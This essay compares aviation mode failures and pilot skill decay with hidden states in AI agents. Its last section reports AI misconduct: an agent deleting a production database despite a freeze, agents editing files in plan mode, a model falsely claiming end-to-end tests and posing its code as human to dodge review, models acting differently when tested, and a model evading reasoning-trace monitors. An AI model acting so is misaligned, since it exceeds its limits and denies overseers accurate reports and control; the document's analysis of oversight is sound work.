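To measure the loss of skill, an airline would have to retest its pilots after different intervals. With ten pilots and a true success rate of 90%, chance alone typically moves the result by nine or ten percentage points. If the airline tested different pilots each time, it would need about 200 per test to reliably detect a fall from 90% to 80%. It would need fewer if it used a finer measure than pass or fail.

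### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 these centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on they used it only on some days.

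Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from about three months before the system arrived and three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The study was observational. The researchers had no comparable centres that went without the AI over the same months, so anything else that changed at that time could have contributed to the fall:

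- The patients were slightly younger afterwards, and adenomas are much rarer in people under 60. There were also more men, who have more adenomas. The fall remained after a statistical adjustment for age group and sex, but an adjustment works only for differences that someone has recorded. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.
- Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.
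- The centre with the highest initial rate had the largest fall. If that rate was partly luck, it would have come down anyway.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the figures cannot show whether the doctors had lost skill or paid less attention on the days without it. More practice would address lost skill but perhaps not inattention.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, though the trial could have missed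 a modest decline.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and may never have come to rely on it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. The Polish result is an early warning that needs to be tested in a better-controlled trial.

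The doctors in both studies also knew when the AI was off. A pilot in a mode failure often doesn't know that the automation has stopped doing its part, so these results are relevant to whether she could do the work unaided, but not to whether she would notice that she had to.

### Rules that require recent practice

Regulators set minimum amounts of practice for some operators. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe the US rules for reactor operators and airline pilots:

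| Who and how often | What the rule requires | Connection with mode failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator, every quarter | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role | Slight, since most shifts are routine |
| Reactor operator, every year | An operating test and practice of specified abnormal events | Close, if the events include false indications and the operator does not know which is coming |
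| Airline pilot, every 90 days | Three take-offs and three landings in the aircraft type | Almost none |

A reactor operator who works fewer than the required shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. The three-landing rule for pilots protects an important skill, but a pilot can meet it with every sensor working and every mode behaving as she expects. Regulators probably count hours and landings because they are easy to count.

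In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots kept up this skill, and was poorly placed to find out how often they practised it.

Gan and Gan propose that organisations whose staff check the work of automation adopt the structure of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on how many errors people must be able to catch, not on hours. For mode failures, an airline could count the unfamiliar faults a pilot has had to diagnose without warning in the past year. It would also have to record how well the pilot diagnosed them, since the pilots in Casner's study who reported such practice performed no better.

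### Skill held in reserve

Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also offer a way to calculate how much skill an organisation should keep in reserve. In their model, people work alongside an automated checker, and when it fails they have to catch errors on their own. People's skill fades from one period to the next, and new training takes time to have any effect.

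Suppose the task requires a skill level of 1, people lose a tenth of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails has no effect until four periods later. People then have to make four decisions with the skill they already have, one when the checker fails and three before the training helps.

| Decision | Skill if they start at 1 | Skill if they start at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
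| When the checker fails | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| One period later | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Two periods later | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Three periods later | 0.729 | 1.000 |

People who start with exactly the required skill are below the requirement by the second decision. Three losses of a tenth leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of the starting skill, so to still meet the requirement after all three, people have to start at 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.372, times the required level.

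This figure is calculated in a model, and Gan and Gan chose the loss rate and the delay for illustration. The figure depends heavily on both. A loss of 5% per period would require a starting level of 1.17, and a loss of 20% would require 1.95. The reserve can be smaller if people maintain their skill by doing the work themselves during the failure, if trainees are already close to finishing, or if the organisation can safely stop work.

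In the model, good automation can also leave people badly prepared for its failure. While a checker works well, extra human skill catches few additional errors, so an organisation that minimises its expected costs will pay for less practice. In one of Gan and Gan's simulations, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raised the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker worked. When the strong checker first failed, people caught only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weak checker. Although these percentages are simulated, they show why an airline cannot judge its pilots' readiness by how smoothly its normal flights go.

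The same arithmetic applies to the gap between training sessions. If pilots lost a tenth of their remaining diagnostic skill every month and trained every six months, they would have to leave each session with 1.88 times the skill they need in order to have enough left by the next one. Short exercises in between, perhaps on a desktop simulator, would reduce that figure. Nobody has measured how fast pilots lose the ability to diagnose mode failures, so airlines currently have to guess at that rate when they set training intervals.

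## When the machine should be changed instead

More practice and shorter gaps between sessions are worth paying for only if a well-prepared operator could prevent the harm. In some failures no operator could prevent it, because there is no sign of trouble or no time to respond. A training designer can identify many of these failures in advance with a simple calculation.

### The time test

Training can carry a risk only if the operator has time to use it:

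time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until recovery is impossible

The clock starts when the failure begins to change what the machine does, which may be long before any alarm. (Boeing's four seconds for the 737 MAX was an estimate of the left-hand side.)

In May 2005, a Dash 8 twin-engine turboprop was climbing away from St John's, Newfoundland. According to ICAO, the crew had mistakenly selected vertical speed mode, at 1,190 feet per minute. Above 8,000 feet the aircraft gradually lost speed for five minutes, until the stick shaker went off at 14,800 feet and 104 knots.

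Nobody timed how long that crew would have needed, but the experiments described earlier provide substitute figures. The slower group of pilots took 136 seconds on average to identify a drifting airspeed, and pilots surprised by a stall took about 4 seconds to make their first input. The total is about 140 seconds, and the crew had roughly 300 before the stick shaker activated, so the failure passes the test easily.

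The real crew had those five minutes, and the stick shaker still went off. Slow failures allow more time, but they are also harder to notice. If the Dash 8 lost 60 knots in five minutes, its speed changed five times more slowly than the displayed speed in the experiment. The averages also don't show how long the slowest pilots took, and those pilots matter most here. A pass therefore means training could work, provided it gives the pilot a reason to check the speed during an uneventful climb.

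### China Airlines flight 140

The fast failure killed 264 of the 271 people on an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994. These times come from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996):

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:14:05 | The first officer, landing by hand, accidentally triggers the go-around lever at about 1,070 feet. Thrust increases and the captain tells him to disengage it |
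| 11:14:18 | Both autopilots come on. The voice recording does not show why |
| Next 18 seconds | The stabilizer moves almost to its nose-up limit while the first officer pushes the nose down |
| About 11:14:48 | The autopilots go off and the stabilizer stays where it is |
| 11:15:02 | The captain takes over at about 510 feet |
| 11:15:11 | Thrust increases again and the aircraft begins to climb steeply |
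| 11:15:25 | The stall warning sounds |
| About 11:15:45 | The aircraft hits the ground beside the runway |

Go-around mode is for abandoning a landing, so it adds thrust and makes the aircraft climb. The first officer still wanted to land, and the captain told him to get back down to the glide path, so he pushed the control column forward. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the stabilizer. The autopilots responded by turning the whole stabilizer the other way. The stabilizer has about three times the area of the elevators, so its effect was bound to exceed theirs eventually.

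According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a history of the accident, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the column would have disconnected the autopilot in any mode except landing and go-around. The first officer also tried the trim switches, which do not work while the autopilot is on. Selecting the landing mode would not have ended go-around mode either. For a while the aircraft moved back towards the glide path, as he wanted, and this hid the growing conflict between the elevator and the stabilizer.

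The crew had few other signs that the stabilizer was moving. The trim wheels turned, but they were outside the pilots' forward view in a dark cockpit, and the sound that normally accompanies trimming was disabled while the autopilot was in command. When the aircraft became too slow, automatic stall protection added thrust, which pushed the nose up further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over without knowing where the stabilizer was and could not hold the nose down. During the attempted go-around, the nose rose to about 53 degrees.

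The stall warning came 67 seconds after the autopilots engaged. In the Delft experiment, even the faster groups of pilots needed about 121 seconds on average to find the best working mode. A crew that had to diagnose the problem first would probably have been too late.

| | Dash 8 | Nagoya, if the crew diagnose first | Nagoya, if the crew disconnect the autopilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice and understand | 136 seconds | 121 seconds, including the action | Unknown |
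| Time to act | 4 seconds | Included above | 4 seconds |
| Time available | About 300 seconds | 67 seconds | 18 seconds, before the stabilizer nears its limit |
| Result | Passes by about 160 seconds | Fails by 54 seconds | Passes if the pilot notices within 14 seconds |

The response times come from other failures and from pilots in simulators, so the results are rough. The table's last column shows how training can sometimes help pilots recover from a fast failure. A memory item such as "if the column feels wrong, disconnect the autopilot" removes most of the time a pilot needs to understand the failure. But the pilot must recognise the force as a sign of trouble. The first officer felt strong resistance and kept pushing because he was trying to follow the captain's instructions.

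### The warning and the modification

Airbus's manual did warn pilots to disconnect the autopilot if they suspected abnormal behaviour, and not to change the flight path with the controls while it was on. It also described how the stabilizer would move against the pilot in these two modes, and called the risk "real". But the manual explained that Airbus had designed the override to protect pilots from abnormal autopilot behaviour, so a pilot could reasonably conclude that pushing against the autopilot was a safe way to overrule it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that neither pilot understood the override well enough, and that unclear descriptions in the manual had contributed.

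Airbus knew of three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, in which pilots had pushed against the autopilot. All three crews recovered. In the 1991 incident, near Moscow, the nose rose to about 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots, and the aircraft climbed and stalled repeatedly before the crew regained control. In June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if the pilot pushed with more than 15 kilograms of force while the aircraft was in go-around mode above 400 feet.

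Airbus classed the change as "recommended", not "mandatory", and the French authorities did not promptly order it. China Airlines put it off until the flight control computers needed repair, so the accident aircraft flew without it. The change would probably have disconnected the autopilots early in the first officer's struggle, at a height where he could still have landed or climbed away.

The commission recommended better training as well as changes to the autopilot, the trim warning and the manual. It also wrote that there is a limit to how thoroughly routine training can teach a crew to deal with rarely used functions in an emergency. Of the NTSB's three recommendations to the FAA, one called for immediate and recurrent training and two for design changes.

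### When training cannot succeed

Time is only one of the limits. Training cannot carry a risk under any of these conditions:

- The operator has no observable sign. No amount of practice helps a pilot respond to something that nobody in the cockpit can detect.
- There is too little time, even if the operator acts before understanding the fault.
- There are too many rare combinations to practise, and no common principle that would let the operator handle them all.
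- A display contradicts the truth, and the operator has no independent source to check it against in the time available.

Machines often give only weak signs that something is wrong. Spencer (2000), in *Cockpit Automation and Mode Confusion*, cites a NASA review of 500 incident reports, in which altitude deviations were the most frequent problem. In aircraft with electronic displays, air traffic controllers detected half of the deviations, even though the crews had signs in front of them. The cockpit's altitude alert prompted only 10% of the recoveries.

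Training can still help operators handle a false display if they have an independent reading to compare it with. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a Boeing 757 on which ice in a pitot tube made the copilot's airspeed read about 100 knots too low. He mistook the overspeed warning for a stall warning and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft reached 380 knots, about 30 above its limit. Neither pilot noticed the message that the airspeeds disagreed. They worked out which reading was wrong because the captain's instrument agreed with the standby one. If all three instruments had shared the blocked tube, comparing them would not have revealed the error.

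### Failures that come from complexity

Rare combinations are the hardest problem to judge because each one may look like a freak event. Sherry and Mauro (2015), in *Functional Complexity Failures and Automation Surprises*, analysed 19 accidents in which airliners with nothing structurally or mechanically wrong slowed until they stalled. They found no consistent trigger, effect on the automation or resulting command. The pilots also lacked obvious cues, and no single remedy would have prevented all 19 accidents.

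Sherry and Mauro call these functional complexity failures. The automation gives an inappropriate command because of how its functions interact in rare circumstances. No component has to break, although a false sensor reading may start the sequence. In *Mitigating functional complexity failures*, also from 2015, they compare such a failure to one that starts a fire and turns off the fire alarm. Asiana flight 214 fits the comparison well, since HOLD left the speed uncontrolled and disabled the low-speed safeguard.

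An airline cannot rehearse every such case because there are too many. Boeing researchers counted about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical airliner. If 8 control thrust, 8 control direction and 9 control height, they can form 576 combinations, and a pilot doing 20 simulator runs a year would need almost 29 years to see each one once. Many of these combinations cannot occur, but each of the others can occur with different sensor faults and in different phases of flight.

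Even so, the accidents may have more in common than the search for a single trigger suggests. An earlier paper, *Design of Cockpit displays to explicitly support flight crew intervention tasks* (Sherry and Mauro, 2014), identifies a subgroup in which the automation had stopped controlling the speed, either because it was no longer connected to the controls or because it had entered a mode that does not pursue a target speed. For the whole subgroup, an instructor can teach pilots to ask what is controlling the speed now. But Sherry and Mauro found that the displays did not explicitly show the answer, and low-speed alerts sound only after the speed has fallen too low. Designers therefore have to make the displays show what is controlling the speed.

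According to the same paper, designers build the automation to a standard of about one failure in 100,000, while the limit for the resulting hazard is one in a billion. Pilots have to make up the difference. If every such failure were dangerous, they would have to catch all but one in 10,000. By the arithmetic used earlier for pass marks, an airline would need almost 30,000 trials without a miss to show this with 95% confidence. Many failures are harmless, so the real requirement is lower, but no training experiment comes close to showing that pilots meet it.

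### The steering of the USS *John S. McCain*

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking other ships in the crowded approach to the Singapore Strait. The sailor at the helm was controlling both the rudder and the engines and had difficulty holding course. The captain ordered him to keep the steering and pass the throttles to the sailor at the next station, called the lee helm. While transferring the throttles on the touchscreens, the crew unknowingly transferred the steering too.

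The helmsman had been holding a little right rudder to stay on course. When steering control moved to the station beside him, the rudder returned to the middle and the ship began to turn left. His wheel no longer had any effect, so he reported that he had lost steering, although nothing was wrong with it.

The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The console could control the ship's two propeller shafts together or separately, and they were not linked. The lee helmsman slowed only the left one, and for more than a minute the faster right shaft pushed the ship further left. About three minutes after the transfer, the destroyer crossed in front of the tanker *Alnic MC* and the two collided, killing ten sailors.

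The helmsman noticed almost at once that he could not steer, and taking the steering back would have needed only a few seconds. The crew ran out of time because they were wrong about why he could not steer.

They had not been trained to find a better one. The Navy's 2017 investigation found that several people on the bridge did not understand how to transfer steering and thrust between stations, and neither did the officer responsible for training standards. Some of the sailors were on loan from the cruiser *Antietam*, whose controls were significantly different.

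The console also made the mistake easier, because the crew were using backup manual mode, in which one station could take the steering without agreement from the station that had it. In its 2019 report, the NTSB included insufficient training and inadequate procedures in the probable cause and traced them to poor oversight by the Navy. It listed the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor, and found that the design of the touchscreen controls had made the crew's errors more likely.

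The NTSB asked the Navy to improve its written procedures, prove that sailors could transfer control in every mode, and provide a console that followed established design standards. It also wanted destroyers with this system to avoid backup manual mode except in emergencies. Such an order can take effect long before a new console is ready, and it does not depend on a sailor diagnosing the problem correctly.

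The Navy expanded ship-handling training for junior officers, and in August 2019 it announced that it would also put physical throttles back on destroyers with the touchscreen system. Crews had said in a survey that they preferred physical throttles. A sailor can see and feel the position of two levers, so this change directly addresses the mismatched shafts. It does less to prevent the accidental transfer of steering, which came from the rules for passing control between stations.

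### Do better displays reduce mode errors?

To find out whether the automation is controlling the speed, a Boeing 777 pilot may have to read three labels: the autothrottle mode, the vertical mode and the autopilot status.

One redesigned display draws a green border around each value that the automation is controlling, so an uncontrolled speed has no border. Twelve people with flying experience and eight aerospace engineers tried both this display and the normal one in five simulated situations. With the borders, they looked at individual points for less time and reported a lower workload. These results show that the display is easier to read, but they don't show that it is safer, because the researchers did not report whether people made fewer mode errors.

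In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (1998), Michael Feary and colleagues compared three groups of airline pilots on a simulated flight. Pilots with special training in the logic of vertical guidance did better than those without it. Pilots who had the same training and a display that described the aircraft's behaviour, instead of naming control modes, did better still. No group had the new display without the training, so the experiment supports using both but cannot show that the display could replace the training.

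Adding emphasis to an existing display seems to help less. The mode display on Boeing aircraft puts a temporary green box around each new mode, yet *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that Boeing's research found pilots still missed 30–40% of the changes. There is moderate evidence that a redesigned display can help pilots understand modes, but only weak evidence that it prevents errors in service, because these experiments were short and took place in simulators.

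A change to the control logic can have stronger evidence behind it. The A300 modification removes one possible cause of disaster whether or not anyone notices the mode, and engineers can verify this by testing the system. It also adds a new indirect mode change, because a pilot who accidentally pushes the column may disconnect the autopilot. Rosenkrans mentions cases in which pilots changed modes by accident because a switch needed so little force. After any such change, the training designer has to update the dependency map and teach the new behaviour.

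### Training now or redesign later

Many human-factors researchers hold that training must not compensate for poor design. Pilots forget their training and have bad days, and when they leave for other jobs, the airline has to pay to train their replacements. A good design protects every pilot. Training can also make it easier to blame the operator. If a course told pilots never to push against the autopilot, a later accident in which a pilot did so looks like disobedience, even if the machine's design made the mistake natural.

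They also doubt that organisations will provide the practice such a policy needs. At a Flight Safety Foundation event, one audience member complained that the industry expects crews to take over manually during any malfunction, yet normally requires them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing.

Operators and regulators reply that they must protect people flying today. Aircraft stay in service for decades, and a redesign needs engineering, testing and approval. In 2006, twelve years after the Nagoya crash, the US amended its rule on flight guidance systems for the first time since 1964. According to Rosenkrans, the industry had relied mainly on policies, procedures and training in the meantime.

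Mauro and colleagues argue that nobody can substantially simplify the automation itself, because it has to handle a complex and changing environment with little help from the pilot. Boeing's designers were more optimistic and presented a concept with only seven modes, which correspond to the way pilots fly by hand. The two views are partly compatible, because a designer can simplify what the pilot has to know without simplifying the underlying software. But Boeing's concept was for a future aircraft, and pilots of existing aircraft still had to manage about 25 modes.

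The measures after Nagoya show how much faster training can be, and also how much of the delay was a choice:

| Measure | Timing |
|---|---|
| Airbus warns all operators about pushing against the autopilot | 9 days after the accident |
| Taiwan's authorities order extra training for A300-600R pilots | 11 days after |
| China Airlines finishes modifying its aircraft | About 19 weeks after |
| France's directive requires the modification | Within 24 months |
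| The FAA's directive requires a manual revision and the modification | Within 10 days and 60 days of taking effect |

Training and warnings came first, as the operators' argument predicts. But the modification had been available for more than ten months before the accident, and once the authorities insisted, the airline installed it within about four months. Operators have good reason to begin training immediately because fleets change slowly, but that is a poor reason to leave a tested modification optional.

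Mauro argues that no single remedy can deal with all automation surprises, so both training and design changes are needed. Training is reasonable as a permanent remedy if the failure passes the time test, the operator has a reliable sign and the airline can show that pilots respond to it. Otherwise, training should be temporary, with a date set for the design change. Until then, the mode should be banned wherever operators can do without it.

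Good operators can make a bad design look acceptable. All three crews who had fought the autopilot before Nagoya saved their aircraft, which may have made the modification seem less urgent than it was.

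## How hidden states in AI systems differ from modes

After the Nagoya crash, engineers could correct the A300's autopilot because they knew which mode had opposed the pilot and could add a condition that would end it. With AI systems, it is rarely so clear what to correct. An overseer is a person who monitors an AI system and can stop or correct it. Increasingly, that system is an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out long tasks with tools such as a file editor or a web browser. The overseer can be wrong about the setting the product displays, which is a mode in the pilot's sense. The overseer can also be wrong about a shift in behaviour that no setting records, or about what the model's written reasoning reveals, neither of which is a mode in that sense.

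### The setting on the screen

Many coding agents have a planning mode, in which the agent should read files and propose changes without making any. An autopilot's mode determines which part of the software moves the elevator, but a planning mode may be little more than a request to the model. Ronacher (2025) examined the planning mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that the model still had the tools for writing files, while the program repeatedly reminded it that it was in read-only mode. Such reminders make a forbidden edit less likely, but the model can still make one.

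Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has edited files while in plan mode. In the thread *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, Carlos_Pineiro, who was running a version from March 2026, complained that the agent had built a feature he had asked it only to plan. A reply for the Cursor team called this a known issue and advised starting a new chat before planning, because the constraint held more reliably early in a session. Regulators would not approve an altitude hold that worked best in the first hour of a flight. In another thread, *Plan mode allows editing files still*, a reply recommended switching to a different model, since the fault was worse with some than with others. The team later reported a fix. Checking the mode label again would not have helped these users, because they really were in plan mode.

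Overseers also declare modes in words. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 documented incidents with AI agents. In one from July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a company founder's production database after he had told it to freeze all changes. The agent's report afterwards mentioned the freeze, so the instruction was still in the conversation.

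A setting is safer when something other than the model enforces it. Anthropic has added an option to Claude Code that makes three file-editing tools refuse to write outside the chosen folders, whatever the permission mode. An overseer would still need to know what the agent can do in other ways, such as by running operating system commands.

The declared setting can also be the choice of model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, automatic monitors checked for suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent risky requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page acknowledges that legitimate work could trigger the switch. At first, only a test version of the command-line program told users about the switch, although the request logs showed which model had answered. This was an indirect mode change with weak annunciation, and a programmer who got a poor answer could easily have blamed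 her own instructions.

Anthropic marks the same kind of switch for its newer models with a notice and a label on the answer. But the less capable model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation, so a user who misses the notice will also get that model's answers to unrelated questions. If she switches back, her original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the switch again.

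Sometimes only the display is wrong. In one version of Claude Code, the header kept showing the old model's name after the user had chosen another, until Anthropic fixed it. In other cases, nothing is displayed. Claude Code has an "auto" mode, in which an automatic check decides whether an action can go ahead without the user's approval. Until a release in November 2026, the main view showed nothing when that check returned no answer about an action by a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* took a similar lack of warning as a sign that all was well.

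### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model that could, by design and without notice, be in a different state from the one the user expected. If a request concerned the development of the most advanced AI models, such as the infrastructure for training them, a safeguard made the answer less useful. The model label was still correct, because the user had selected Fable 5 and Fable 5 was answering. According to the original documentation, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, this safeguard would not be visible to the user.

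Anthropic expected its covert safeguard limiting Claude Fable 5's capabilities to affect about 0.03% of traffic, or roughly one request in 3,300 (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). People who build large models would have met it far more often. Anthropic argued that the safeguard would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. Researchers replied that a tool should either do the job or tell the user that it won't. Willison reports that Anthropic apologised within about a day and changed the safeguard so that flagged requests now visibly fall back to an older model.

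Pilots of the 737 MAX had no description of MCAS, whereas Fable's users had a description of the safeguard in a 319-page document but couldn't tell when it was active. A user who suspected it was active could have asked a different model the same question, but one weak answer would prove little, because language models also give weak answers for ordinary reasons.

### A shift that no setting records

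Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because developers decide whether a model is safe largely by testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test, but engineers had written that function and investigators could find it in the code. Evaluation awareness in a language model emerges from training, without anyone writing it in.

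In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, report training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. In tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions rarer. OpenAI and Apollo Research therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

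Developers still have this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, describes the rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized", so someone reading the model's reasoning would miss some of it. Anthropic also measured grader awareness, the model's attention to how its work will be scored, which increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Testing and deployment therefore differ in a way that could affect the model's behaviour, though this doesn't prove that it behaves worse in deployment.

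Suppose an agent passes all 29 trials needed to support a 90% success rate, but recognises 20 of them as tests. Only the other nine provide direct evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and nine successes out of nine support a rate of only about 72%. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because nobody knows which nine trials they were.

An engineer could list the four conditions that put the 737's autothrottle into retard flare mode, but no such list exists for evaluation awareness. An odd file name or an implausibly convenient password might contribute to it, more in some models than in others. Evaluation awareness can also be present in varying degrees, and the overseer has no button to turn it off.

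### Written reasoning is not an annunciation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is the closest thing an overseer has to a running display of what the agent is doing. An overseer may mistake a sentence in the trace, such as "I will only read these files", for a mode indication like ALT ARMED on a pilot's display.

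But the autopilot's software sets both the mode and the annunciation, and engineers can test the connection between them. The model produces both its trace and its actions through the same learned process, and nothing guarantees that the two will match. In this respect the trace is more like a pilot's callout, which the pilot may make only out of habit.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. It also cites evidence that a model's reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. An agent can also generate text faster than anyone can read it carefully.

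OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that Astra's traces were less dependable for monitoring than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it escaped the monitors that read the traces.

Those results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do under pressure rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra respects security limits better than Sol overall, and that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the monitor that raised those flags relied partly on the traces, less revealing traces could account for some of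 the fall. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

The traces may also become harder to read. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's traces as denser than before, with more jargon. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that passes data through the same parts of the network repeatedly. They worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about competitors extending the technique until people could not read any of a model's reasoning steps.

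For now, a trace is good evidence when it reveals a problem and weak evidence when it doesn't. If an agent writes that it will skip the tests and report success, the overseer should stop it. If it writes that all the tests passed, she should check the test log.

### Autopilot modes and AI states compared

An AI product's declared modes have a lot in common with an autopilot's, so they get their own column here.

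| Question | Autopilot mode | Declared mode of an AI product | Undeclared shift, such as evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone list the states? | Yes, though their combinations are numerous | Yes, the settings | No. Researchers name one pattern at a time and look for it |
| Does a specification cover the transitions? | Yes, though software versions can differ | Yes for the setting, but not for how well the model obeys it | No |
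| Does the operator or overseer see the state? | Usually, though the label can be ambiguous | Usually, but some notices came late or never | No. The trace may mention it |
| Can an instructor reproduce a failure? | Yes, by feeding a false value to the simulator | Partly, because the same request can end differently | Poorly, because the exercise is itself a test |
| Does the knowledge survive an update? | Often for years | Sometimes only for days | Unknown until someone measures again |

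An AI agent's failure can be hard to reproduce in training. A simulator programmer can block a pitot tube at 5,700 feet for every pilot in the airline, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent that deleted a file on Monday may leave it alone on Tuesday when given the same request. Wang and colleagues add that the same model can fail differently on the same task if someone has configured it to do more between check-ins with the user. An instructor can replay a recording of the failure so that the trainee can practise noticing it, but the recorded agent cannot respond to her actions.

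The other large difference is how often the systems are updated. Boeing used much the same autothrottle logic on its wide-body aircraft for about thirty years. Between 30 October and 10 November 2026, Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code had seven dated entries, and five of them described changes to auto mode. After one of these changes, Claude Code in some installations asks the user or refuses the action when the usual check is unavailable, instead of falling back on a built-in check. Most such changes are small and many make the product safer, but a training slide about auto mode could be wrong within a week.

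A new model changes more than the settings. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5.1 allowed some searches for software vulnerabilities but otherwise aimed to block the same risky exchanges as before. A security team that had learned which requests caused a fallback in Fable 5 had to relearn part of that list.

### The system card as a manual

A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tested abilities, limits and risks. It is the closest thing to an aircraft manual that most overseers will get, and much of it is useful. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains which subjects trigger the safeguards. It also gives worked examples of the model's failures inside Anthropic. In separate cases, the model declared a software release healthy without checking it properly, claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it had not, and tried to pass off its code as a human's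 to avoid a second review. An instructor could build an exercise from each case, since they describe symptoms an overseer can look for.

Documentation can answer the seven questions for a manual entry more fully for some changes in an AI system's behavior than for others. Anthropic's card and help page together cover nearly all of them for the visible fallback to another model: a classifier flags the request, a less capable model answers, a notice appears, harmless requests sometimes trigger the switch, and the user can edit the message and select the first model again. For evaluation awareness, Anthropic can report in the card how often it detected the behavior in particular tests, but nobody has a complete list of what triggers it or how it ends.

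A card also describes the model as its developer tested it, but an overseer works with that model inside a particular product, with particular permissions and perhaps a thousand pages of company documents in its context. Wang and colleagues found that what people can see, stop and undo depends on this configuration as well as on the model, and no developer can test every customer's configuration. For the Fable 5 card, Anthropic ran some tests on Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards and others on Fable 5 with them, so the reader has to check which of the two a result applies to.

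Outsiders can't confirm everything in a system card either. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that several of the strongest benchmark results depended on internal methods or large computing budgets that others lack. It also objected that the card placed setbacks under a reassuring headline, including the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula found similar problems at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did in some areas. An overseer who reads only the summary is in roughly the same position as a pilot who has read about the 777's low-speed safeguard but skipped the notes.

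Even a careful reader of the card may have outdated information. Anthropic published the card on 9 June 2026 and replaced its description of the hidden safeguard on 11 June. The changelog records the replacement, which is good practice, but a team that had based its training on the first version would have had to know to check the changelog.

### Could a model's internal activity supply the display?

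Interpretability is the study of the numbers a model computes between receiving text and producing a response. If researchers could detect evaluation awareness from those numbers, an overseer might get an annunciation that did not depend on what the model wrote.

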